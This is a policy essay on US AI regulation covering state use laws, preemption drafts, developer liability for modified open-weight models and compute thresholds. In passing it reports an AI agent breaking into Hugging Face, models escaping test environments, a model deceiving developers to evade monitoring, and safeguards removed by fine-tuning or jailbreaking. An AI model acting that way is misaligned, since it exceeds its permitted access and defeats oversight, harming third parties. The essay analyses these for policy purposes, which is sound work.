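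The first act was meant to prevent discrimination, but the second mostly requires that people be told what happened to them. Lawmakers removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. They also dropped impact assessments, a change that Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links to mounting concern about overregulation. Developers of these systems no longer have to report discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days of finding them, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. A law on use therefore met much the same resistance as the frontier bills.

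Suppose the Denver bank's system gives an applicant a low score and the bank refuses her a loan. The bank must have told her beforehand that it uses such a system, though a prominent notice or link is enough. After the refusal, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell her how to find out the system's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used.

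She can ask the bank to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant evidence and may not simply default to the system's output. This review is probably her most valuable right, but the bank only has to offer it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bank must also keep records for three years.

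Federal credit law already requires banks to send a notice when they refuse a loan. Colorado lets a bank use that notice if it also contains what the state requires, which could reduce much of the new paperwork to a few extra sentences. This supports the claim that existing law covers lending fairly well. Employers that reject job applicants have no similar option.

A company that sells a system for consequential decisions must tell deployers about its intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. The duty doesn't apply to a general-purpose model that nobody marketed, configured or licensed for such decisions. If the bank builds a scoring tool on such a model without the developer's involvement, it may have to explain a refusal while knowing little about how the model works.

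The law exempts several large groups:

- insurers, in their insurance business, if they are subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms
- most health-care providers and health plans, although they must give patients a general notice and fuller details when a system helps decide on financial assistance
- medical devices that the FDA oversees

The insurance and health exemptions don't cover hiring, so a hospital that uses AI to rank nurses' job applications has the same duties as the bank.

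The act applies regardless of revenue or number of employees, so a landlord with three flats who relies on a tenant-screening score is as much a deployer as a national bank. Rules on use protect small companies, as Perault argues, but mainly those that develop AI. They also place duties on a far larger number of small users, while the frontier laws bind only a handful of companies.

This many deployers are also hard to police. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until at least 2030, deployers will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law an extra $46,190 for the fiscal year in which the law takes effect, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional employee. a16z is right that rules on use need well-funded enforcement, which Colorado has not provided.

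### Texas's law and its focus on intent

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, covers far more systems but requires far less. It defines a deployer as anyone who deploys an AI system for use in Texas, which includes a bank whose chatbot only answers questions about fees. The bank is also a developer if it builds a system and provides it to others in the state.

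Most of the act concerns harmful intent. Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. The act also prohibits systems whose sole purpose is to violate constitutional rights or to produce child sexual abuse material. State and local government agencies have extra restrictions, including a ban on social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unfair treatment.

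Texas requires only government agencies and health-care providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI. This covers hospitals, though Colorado mostly exempts their decisions about patients from its own law. The Texas law doesn't require a bank to tell customers that a machine is answering them, or to explain why its system refused a loan.

The focus on intent leaves out many of the harms people worry about. Suppose a lender trains a system on old loan decisions, and the system rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as other qualified applicants. The lender may have meant no harm, and under the act, a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. A federally insured bank also counts as complying with the discrimination section if it follows all banking laws. The act therefore adds almost nothing to existing law on lending, which fits the view that existing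 law is enough but leaves any gaps in place.

Only the attorney general can sue, though licensing agencies can impose some sanctions. The attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. A company also escapes liability if it discovers the violation through its own testing, which gives companies a good reason to test.

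One clause bars the attorney general from seeking a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. A developer could therefore build a system with a prohibited purpose and owe no penalty until somebody deployed it.

### Duties for ordinary businesses and individuals

A shop that uses a rented frontier model to write product descriptions has no duties under the frontier laws. In Colorado it has none under S.B. 26-189 either, and in Texas it only has to avoid using the model for purposes state law prohibits.

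Customers may still take on some duties through contracts. According to PYMNTS, the law firm Taft expects vendor contracts and procurement terms to include developers' compliance obligations. For instance, a developer that must report incidents within 72 hours might require its customers to notify it within 24. The customer would owe that duty to the developer, not to the government.

Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes or help with a letter has no duties under any of these laws. Someone who rents out an apartment in Colorado is probably doing business there, and would be a deployer if they used a screening system to help choose the tenant. Someone who uses a model to commit fraud breaks ordinary criminal law.

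### The June draft's line between development and use

The Great American AI Act draft used this distinction to divide power between the federal government and the states. It would have banned state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not state laws on use and deployment, laws of general applicability or common-law remedies, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. a16z's roadmap proposes a similar division, with Congress leading on development and states policing harmful use.

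The draft, as quoted by DLA Piper, defined development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". Trahan's office said the draft would displace state laws including AB 2013 and part of California's law on watermarking AI-generated content. DLA Piper expected laws on companion chatbots to survive. Colorado's duties on lenders would probably have survived too, because they apply when a bank uses a system to make a decision.

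Other laws are harder to classify as regulating development or use. A state that wants to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide could require developers to train and test their models to prevent this before release, or it could prohibit companies from offering a chatbot that does it. The developer might do the same work under either law, but the draft would probably have preempted only the first. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise warns that the distinction becomes less clear when a chatbot law requires changes to training or design. States could have avoided much of the preemption by regulating results, unless courts looked beyond the wording of the laws.

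Developers also keep training models after release. If a company releases a model in January, retrains it in March and releases the new version in April, the March retraining was "prior to its deployment" only if the April version counts as a separate model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the distinction between regulating use and regulating development "breaks down under scrutiny", because the developer controls the training data, the fine-tuning and the safety techniques, and "all core safety work happens here". That overstates the case. A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications decides whether a loan officer reviews each refusal, which may matter more to applicants than anything the developer does. But if the bank finds bias in a closed model, it usually can't retrain it, and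 can only adjust how it uses the model, complain or switch to another.

### What a user cannot prevent

The frontier laws mainly address dangers that a business user can't control. S.B. 53 requires developers to report the theft of a model's parameters if it leads to death or injury, but the bank never holds the parameters, so it can't protect them. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, which can happen inside the laboratory before any customer has access. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how the developer secures unreleased parameters and decides whether to use a model internally, which the bank couldn't explain for somebody else's model.

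The bank also can't test a model for the most dangerous abilities. It can check whether the model scores loan applicants fairly, because it has the applications and knows who repaid, but it employs no chemists who could check whether the model would help somebody make a nerve agent. And it normally sees only the version with safeguards, which may refuse questions that a jailbroken or stolen copy would answer.

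Perault's comparison with hammers doesn't apply here, because a hammer still in the factory doesn't endanger the public. Governments do regulate the maker when making or storing something is itself dangerous, as with explosives and deadly pathogens. They also require approval for new drugs and airliners before sale.

Punishing harmful use works best when officials can find the culprit and the culprit can pay for the damage. Both conditions are often met when a lender discriminates. They are much less likely to be met after an attack with a biological weapon, because the attacker may be dead or abroad and no individual could compensate thousands of victims.

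The best reply is that users don't need to take on these duties, because theft and terrorism are already crimes and a developer has its own reasons to guard a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In their podcast, Perault and his colleagues also argue that lawmakers should wait to regulate development until they better understand AI's marginal risks, the danger it adds to what people could already do. The frontier texts partly reflect this point. For example, the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form elsewhere.

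a16z also concedes a good deal. Its roadmap suggests that a federal office could test models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for the ability to evade human control. It would also let Congress require developers of the more powerful base models to disclose who built them, when they were released, what they are for, which languages they support and on what terms people may use them. That is close to the short report that S.B. 53 requires from every frontier developer. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about safety frameworks, incident reports and models that companies use internally.

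On those points the case for rules on developers is stronger. A developer whose model is stolen loses its commercial value, but other people suffer most of the harm if the thief uses it for an attack, so the developer has too little reason to spend money on security. Waiting for better evidence about marginal risk is reasonable only if officials have a way to get it, and the companies hold much of it. The roadmap's federal testing office could collect some, but the proposal doesn't say developers would have to give it access to their models before release.

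## Holding the original developer responsible for later uses

Laws that regulate how AI is used hold a bank responsible for what it does with a model it rents. Some lawmakers and advocates want the original developer to be responsible for later harm, even if someone else has changed the model.

None of the three state frontier laws holds the original developer responsible for later uses. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, recounts that California's lawmakers dropped liability provisions before passing S.B. 53. An injured person can still sue the developer under ordinary tort law, but usually has to prove carelessness, and a court may decide that a later wrongdoer, not the developer, caused the harm.

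### Why the first developer should pay

The original developer chooses the training data and decides how much to test the model and whether to publish its parameters. A company that spends $250 on fine-tuning starts with abilities that cost $150 million to create. If the modified model is good at breaking into computer networks, most of that skill probably came from the original training.

A commentary on S.B. 1047 from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. A developer that must pay for every disaster will look for ways to make its system safe, rather than just meet a regulator's requirements. It can also buy insurance and spread the cost over all its customers, which a hospital cannot do after a cyberattack.

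A reader of Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional pointed out in a comment that a bystander has no contract with the developer, so if a careless developer doesn't pay, the bystander bears the loss. This is a good argument for making careless developers pay, but it doesn't show that careful ones should.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would apply the existing tort rule for ultrahazardous activities to advanced AI. Under that rule, a company that blasts rock with explosives pays for the damage even if it took every precaution. Porcaro's main example is an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Reuters reported that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. The incident is the easiest case for developer liability because OpenAI both trained and ran the model.

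In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published a model bill that extends strict liability to copies of an AI model that other people run. A developer that publishes a model's parameters would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any derivative. Deployers, cloud providers, universities and end users would be exempt, and the developer could not use contracts to pass the cost to them.

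### S.B. 1047's duties for copies and modified versions

S.B. 1047 made the original developer responsible for most "covered model derivatives", including exact copies and lightly fine-tuned versions. What the developer owed depended partly on whether it controlled the copy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the duties in the June 2024 version:

| Duty | Copies the developer controls | Copies it does not control |
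|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut the copy down | Yes | No |
| Protect the copy against unsafe modification | Yes | No |
| Before release, put reasonable safeguards in place against critical harm | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold the model if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes |

The shutdown duty caused the most alarm. Before training began, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". This meant the developer had to be able to switch off copies on its own servers, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running on theirs. The committee assured open-source developers that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

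That was true, but the last two duties in the table had no such limit. A developer planning to publish a model's parameters would have had to consider what modified copies might do. If a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning could turn the model into an expert assistant for making nerve agents, the bill could have prohibited its release even if no one had modified it yet.

Under the bill, a developer had to pay for someone's misuse of a copy only if the attorney general showed a violation. The attorney general could then seek a civil penalty and damages for the people harmed. Courts could also disregard a corporate structure set up to avoid liability, so moving the model into a subsidiary with no assets might not have protected the parent.

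### The SAFE AI draft's liability clause

The SAFE AI Act draft appears to go further. Hashim and colleagues describe it as "holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third-parties". It is unclear from their description whether this covers a fine-tuned version of a model.

One question is whether a model still belongs to its original developer after another company has retrained it. "Their models" most naturally means models the developer made or runs, and a heavily retrained version fits that phrase less well than an exact copy does.

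The other question is whose intention counts. Suppose a criminal fine-tunes an open-weight model and uses it to rob a bank, which the developer never intended. If the developer's intention counts, the clause could cover almost every crime committed with the model. If the intention of the person running the model counts, the clause covers accidents such as OpenAI's and leaves deliberate misuse to other laws.

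The second reading fits the sponsors' stated concerns better. When they released the outline in November, Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies' "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", according to her office. A developer can prevent that kind of accident because it controls the test. Congress should state which reading it means, since the first would expose developers to far more lawsuits.

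Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models.

### How the AI LEAD Act divides liability

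Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) on 29 September 2025, according to the National Law Review. Durbin presented it mainly as a way to protect children from harmful chatbots, in a statement published by Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The bill has no compute or revenue threshold, so it would cover a small company's chatbot as well as a frontier model.

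The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* gives an injured person four grounds for suing a developer:

- careless design
- inadequate warnings or instructions
- a broken express promise about the product
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even in a foreseeable misuse

The last ground is strict liability, under which a developer can be held liable even if it "exercised all possible care". To win a claim that the design was defective, the injured person normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

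Under this bill, a deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal use. A deployer is usually safe from a lawsuit if the developer is in court and able to pay. But it becomes liable as a developer if it causes the harm by intentionally misusing the product, or if it makes a "substantial modification". Such a modification must change the product's purpose, function, design or intended use in a way the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.

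That last condition works badly for open-weight models. Many open licences allow any modification, so the developer has arguably authorised every change. Even if a licence prohibits removing the safeguards, every developer knows that some people will do it anyway, so the developer has probably anticipated the change. More predictable abuse is therefore less likely to count as a substantial modification.

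A company that fine-tunes a model could still be liable as a developer, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs" an AI system, and its definition of design includes fine-tuning. A court could therefore treat the company as the developer of the new version while the original developer stayed liable for defects in the old one. This seems fair, but the bill should provide for it more directly.

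The original developer escapes strict liability only for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification", so it can still be strictly liable if its own design contributed to the harm. Even when a modification was the sole cause, the developer has no express protection against the other three grounds for liability, though the injured person would still have to show that the developer's own conduct or product caused the harm.

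### The open-weight objection

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, suspend a customer and fix a fault for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for downloaded copies. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can get around its safeguards through fine-tuning or jailbreaking.

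The developer would therefore take on a risk of unknown size, because it doesn't know how many copies exist, what people have done to them or how long they will stay in use. An insurer would have trouble pricing this risk, and the developer could not reduce it later by behaving better, so the safest response is to keep the model closed.

Shortly before the California Assembly voted on S.B. 1047 in August 2024, the libertarian magazine Reason argued that the bill would make developers liable for other people's harmful modifications without saying which safeguards would protect them. The claim about liability is overstated, because developers were liable only if they violated the bill. The complaint about safeguards is fairer, because "reasonable safeguards" means little for a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. The same objection is stronger against the SAFE AI draft if its clause covers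 modified copies and requires no proof of carelessness.

Open release also has benefits that its critics sometimes underrate. Slater describes a letter supporting it that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed in summer 2026. The signatories argued that open-weight models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and can improve security. They asked for targeted measures against genuine risks instead of sweeping restrictions.

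The developer receives only a small part of these benefits, which weakens LawAI's answer that strict liability merely makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to a $10 billion disaster, an expected loss of $10 million a year. A closed developer with $5 billion in revenue could cover this by raising prices 0.2 percent. An open-weight developer that earns $20 million a year from hosting its model would lose half its revenue, and might stop releasing models even if they did the public far more good than harm.

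American developers also compete with Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI and proposes a "safe harbor", a legal protection for developers that meet set conditions. If liability drove American developers out of the open-weight market, businesses would use Chinese models, and an injured American would have more trouble collecting from a Chinese developer.

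The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this problem. If the original developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, a deployer can be liable for everything the developer would have owed. An American bank that used a Chinese open-weight model would therefore take on much of the developer's legal risk, which would give the bank a reason to prefer a model from a company it could sue. But American businesses would bear the cost, including small ones that could not judge the risk.

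### Three ways to limit the liability

The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill limits liability to foreseeable harm. This protects a developer from bizarre accidents, but it offers less protection when someone removes an open-weight model's safeguards, which is among the most foreseeable things people do with such a model. The bill's five-year limit is more useful because it gives an insurer a date on which the risk ends, and better models will probably have replaced the old one by then.

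Lawmakers could also require developers to take reasonable care instead of imposing strict liability. California's legislators moved toward this standard in August 2024, when they replaced a requirement of "reasonable assurance" in S.B. 1047 with a duty to take "reasonable care". Under that standard, a court would judge what the developer did before release, when it still had control, and would not hold it responsible for failing to recall copies afterwards.

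A developer can take real precautions at that stage. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data. It can also fine-tune a test copy to remove the safeguards and see what the model can then do, as OpenAI did before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. If a test copy gives expert help with a biological weapon, the developer can keep that model closed and still publish models that pass.

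*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) describes how developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. This is usually an argument against liability, but it is also a good reason to expect more care beforehand, since open-weight developers have to find mistakes before release that closed developers could correct afterward. LawAI likewise recommends adjusting a developer's obligations according to whether anyone could contain and remedy the harm.

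The drawback of a reasonable-care rule is that some victims get nothing from the developer. If the developer ran sensible tests and an unknown criminal later found a way around them, the victims can sue only the criminal. Even when a developer was careless, victims may struggle to prove it, because the evidence is in the developer's files.

The remaining option is to pass responsibility to whoever changes the model. A draft federal statute by Ball treats a person who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model's parameters as the developer of that version. This is simple and gives the modifier a reason to be careful. Taken literally, though, it would transfer responsibility after even a trivial change. For example, a hotel company that fine-tuned a model on its refund policy would become the developer of that version, even though it had done nothing to change the model's knowledge of chemistry.

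The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, which is based on product liability, has a narrower rule. Its summary treats the original developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. The purposes clause in the full text leaves out "unforeseeably". Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model could be a substantial change, but it is a foreseeable one, so the developer would stay responsible for it under the summary's wording but might not under the purposes clause.

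The best rule would depend on who runs the model. Strict liability makes sense when a developer's own agent breaks into another company's systems, because the developer can monitor the agent and stop it. For copies it doesn't control, the developer should owe reasonable care before release, which includes considering easy and predictable modifications. A company that modifies a copy should be liable for its own changes. This would leave some victims without full compensation, but it would avoid punishing a careful developer for releasing a model that does far more good than harm.

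### A hospital shut down by a modified model

Suppose an American company publishes the 300-billion-parameter model from earlier. For about $500, a small security firm fine-tunes it on 200 million tokens so that it stops refusing to attack computer systems. The firm uses it to test a client's defences. During one test, the model follows a connection into a hospital company's network and shuts the network down, causing $1.2 billion in losses. The firm has $10 million of insurance and almost no other assets.

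| Text | Does the original developer pay? | Does the security firm pay? |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047, June 2024 version | Only if its safeguards or its decision to release the model broke the rules | Not under the bill |
| SAFE AI draft | Yes, if the modified copy still counts as its model | Only if it counts as a developer |
| AI LEAD Act | Its share, if the original model was defective or the developer was careless | Its share, as developer of the modified version |
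| Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill | Yes, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable | Probably not, if it counts as a deployer |
| Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill | Yes, if the model was defective and the change was foreseeable | Yes, for its contribution to the harm |

Either company could also owe damages for negligence under ordinary tort law, and the security firm almost certainly would.

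Under S.B. 1047, the attorney general would have to show that the original developer broke one of the bill's rules, perhaps by never testing how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards. The civil penalty for a first violation would be at most about $15 million, but damages could be far larger.

The AI LEAD Act refers to harm to businesses, but its list of who may sue includes only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The hospital company might have no right to sue under the bill unless a court read "individual" to include companies.

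If the hospital company could sue, it might argue that the developer should have removed attack code from the training data. The developer might reply that removing it would also have made the model worse at defending networks. If the court assigned 30 percent of the harm to the developer and 70 percent to the security firm, the developer would owe $360 million and the firm $840 million. The firm's insurance would pay only $10 million, so the hospital company would collect $370 million and bear the other $830 million.

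Under ordinary joint and several liability, by contrast, an injured person can collect the whole amount from any one of those responsible. The developer would pay the full $1.2 billion, then try to recover the firm's share. The AI LEAD Act uses the same phrase but limits it to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". It allows a deployer to be held liable in place of a developer that can't pay, but has no matching rule that holds a developer liable when the company that modified its model is insolvent.

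## Whether size thresholds catch the companies that create the risk

The argument for binding only a few very large developers depends on dangerous abilities staying with them. Evidence from 2026 only partly supports this. New abilities tend to appear first at a handful of rich companies, but smaller companies match them within months, and even the rich companies often train their models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

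### How many models are above 10^26 operations

In May 2026, CSIS counted three models in Epoch AI's data at or above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On that count, a law with that threshold would have bound two companies. Grok 4.5, released in July, is probably a fourth.

Training compute may explain why Anthropic was missing from the count. On 4 December its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported the statement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less".

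"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, probably passed 10^26. If so, Anthropic counts as a large frontier developer under California law and needs a safety framework. But it could still release a Claude model below the threshold without a transparency report, and it would not have to report incidents that involve only that model. McCandlish said relying on 10^26 alone had left the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. He conceded that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so his claim about OpenAI is weaker evidence than what he said about Claude.

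Counts at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations differ even more. CSIS's figures imply about eighteen models in May 2026, while a list that Epoch AI published around mid-2025 had 33. A model's training compute doesn't fall over time, so the two counts must use different rules about what to include. Epoch's list has eight models with no compute estimate, among them OpenAI's o3 and several video generators. Its 33 models came from a dozen developers, including Mistral, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

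### How outsiders estimate compute

If a developer publishes its parameters and training tokens, the usual formula gives a decent estimate. If it doesn't, outsiders often start from the chips. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on LessWrong, has a calculation for Mythos that supposes 200,000 H100 chips running for three months (7.9 million seconds). Each chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, and the calculation assumes that training achieves 40 percent of that:

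200,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations

Every input here is a guess. The same chips would perform about half as many operations in the same time with 16-bit arithmetic. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* also estimates 1.3 × 10^27 operations for a leading 2026 model. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, but cut that to about a quarter as much after the December disclosure.

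When Epoch knows too little about the chips used to train a model, it estimates the model's compute from its test scores. It plots scores against compute for models with known figures, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. To check the method, Epoch hid the known compute figures one at a time and estimated them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

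Errors of that size can change a model's apparent legal status. Epoch's 2025 list put GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the American threshold, but a year later CSIS counted the model as above it. The method also tends to overestimate the compute used for newer models, because better training techniques let them reach the same scores with less. A regulator could ask a developer for its records, but it would need a reason, and a high test score is no longer a good reason to ask.

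### Forecasts of covered models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) forecast that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. Epoch AI first projected the compute of each year's largest training run from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, that compute grew 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then distributed compute among other models in roughly the proportions seen since 2010 and counted how many passed the threshold.

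| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest chip cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

Epoch also gives 80 percent intervals around each scenario to reflect uncertainty in inputs, such as chip prices, that don't vary between scenarios. The forecast covers only notable, publicly known models and counts a base model and its later fine-tuned versions as one. It also counts models rather than the companies the laws bind, and one company could easily train ten of the thirty models.

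So far the forecast looks too high. It predicted about ten models above the threshold by 2026, but CSIS found three in May. Secrecy explains some of the gap, since outsiders can't count models whose training compute they can't estimate. But developers also stopped making every flagship much bigger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT releases were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 fell short of the 10^27 operations needed to continue the pattern.

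People on both sides of the debate have expected a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations to cover more companies as training runs grow. But if developers keep improving their models without much larger training runs, the number of dangerous models could rise faster than the number of covered ones.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between an open-weight model's release and that of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The gap widens every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days.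 Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer delays, especially in cybersecurity.

| Source | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Scores on a general index | 3 months for Kimi, 6 for Ergo |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Average gap on Epoch's general index since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
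| AISI, 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Scores on Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap at 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag from task length. It finds that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, and that the length they can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind.

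Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, then seven months old. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in internal tests of earlier open-weight models, so the gap seems to be shrinking.

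The general indexes may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train towards well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, puts their lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

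This is little comfort if what models could do last spring was already dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The same abilities also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during the OpenAI breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

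On these figures, reports from the largest developers would give officials three to ten months' warning of what cheaper models will do. A software company can fix many security flaws in that time, but S.B. 53 took almost nine months to pass. The warning could be longer, because Raschka counts from public release and developers may have had equally strong models in private before that. That possibility makes the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use more valuable than they look, if state officials read them promptly.

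### Doing more with less compute

Engineers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites a common rule of thumb that efficiency doubles every 16 months. It warns that a fixed compute threshold will eventually miss powerful new models while still flagging inefficient old ones. The 16-month figure comes from older work on image recognition. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the doubling time for language models was closer to eight months.

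The difference between the two rates is large. President Biden's order set the 10^26 figure 37 months ago, at the end of October 2023. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, a developer could now match a 10^26 model of that time with

10^26 ÷ 2^(37/16) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

At the eight-month rate, the figure is about 4 × 10^24, or 4 percent of the threshold. Nobody knows the rate well enough to write it into a statute, but at either rate the threshold would have lost much of its original meaning.

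One counterargument is that many of these improvements work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a new design that saves 10 percent on a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. Small developers would then gain much less from published research than the averages suggest, and the biggest companies would stay ahead. That fits the evidence on who gets there first. It is less reassuring about the companies close behind, whose training runs of 10^24 or 10^25 operations are not small in this sense.

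Followers can also use distillation. In its January 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had produced. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 47 percent for a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. Even if every example ran to 10,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, a tiny fraction of any legal threshold. The test covered mathematics, not weapons, and a distilled model rarely outperforms the model it learned from. Still, the result suggests that most of the compute goes into developing an ability the first time.

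The thresholds also don't count the compute used to run a model. Many models now give better answers when given longer to work, so a customer with a bigger budget can get a more capable system from the same model. At the chip price assumed earlier, $1,000 buys about 7 × 10^20 operations, so each Firefox attack took less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute threshold for a frontier model. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

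Legislators could not easily add this to the count, because a developer can't know at release how much its customers will spend. But legislators could require safety tests to give the model a generous budget.

Researchers broadly agree that even modest fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. AISI found that the safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass in any case, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

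### Which developers the thresholds miss

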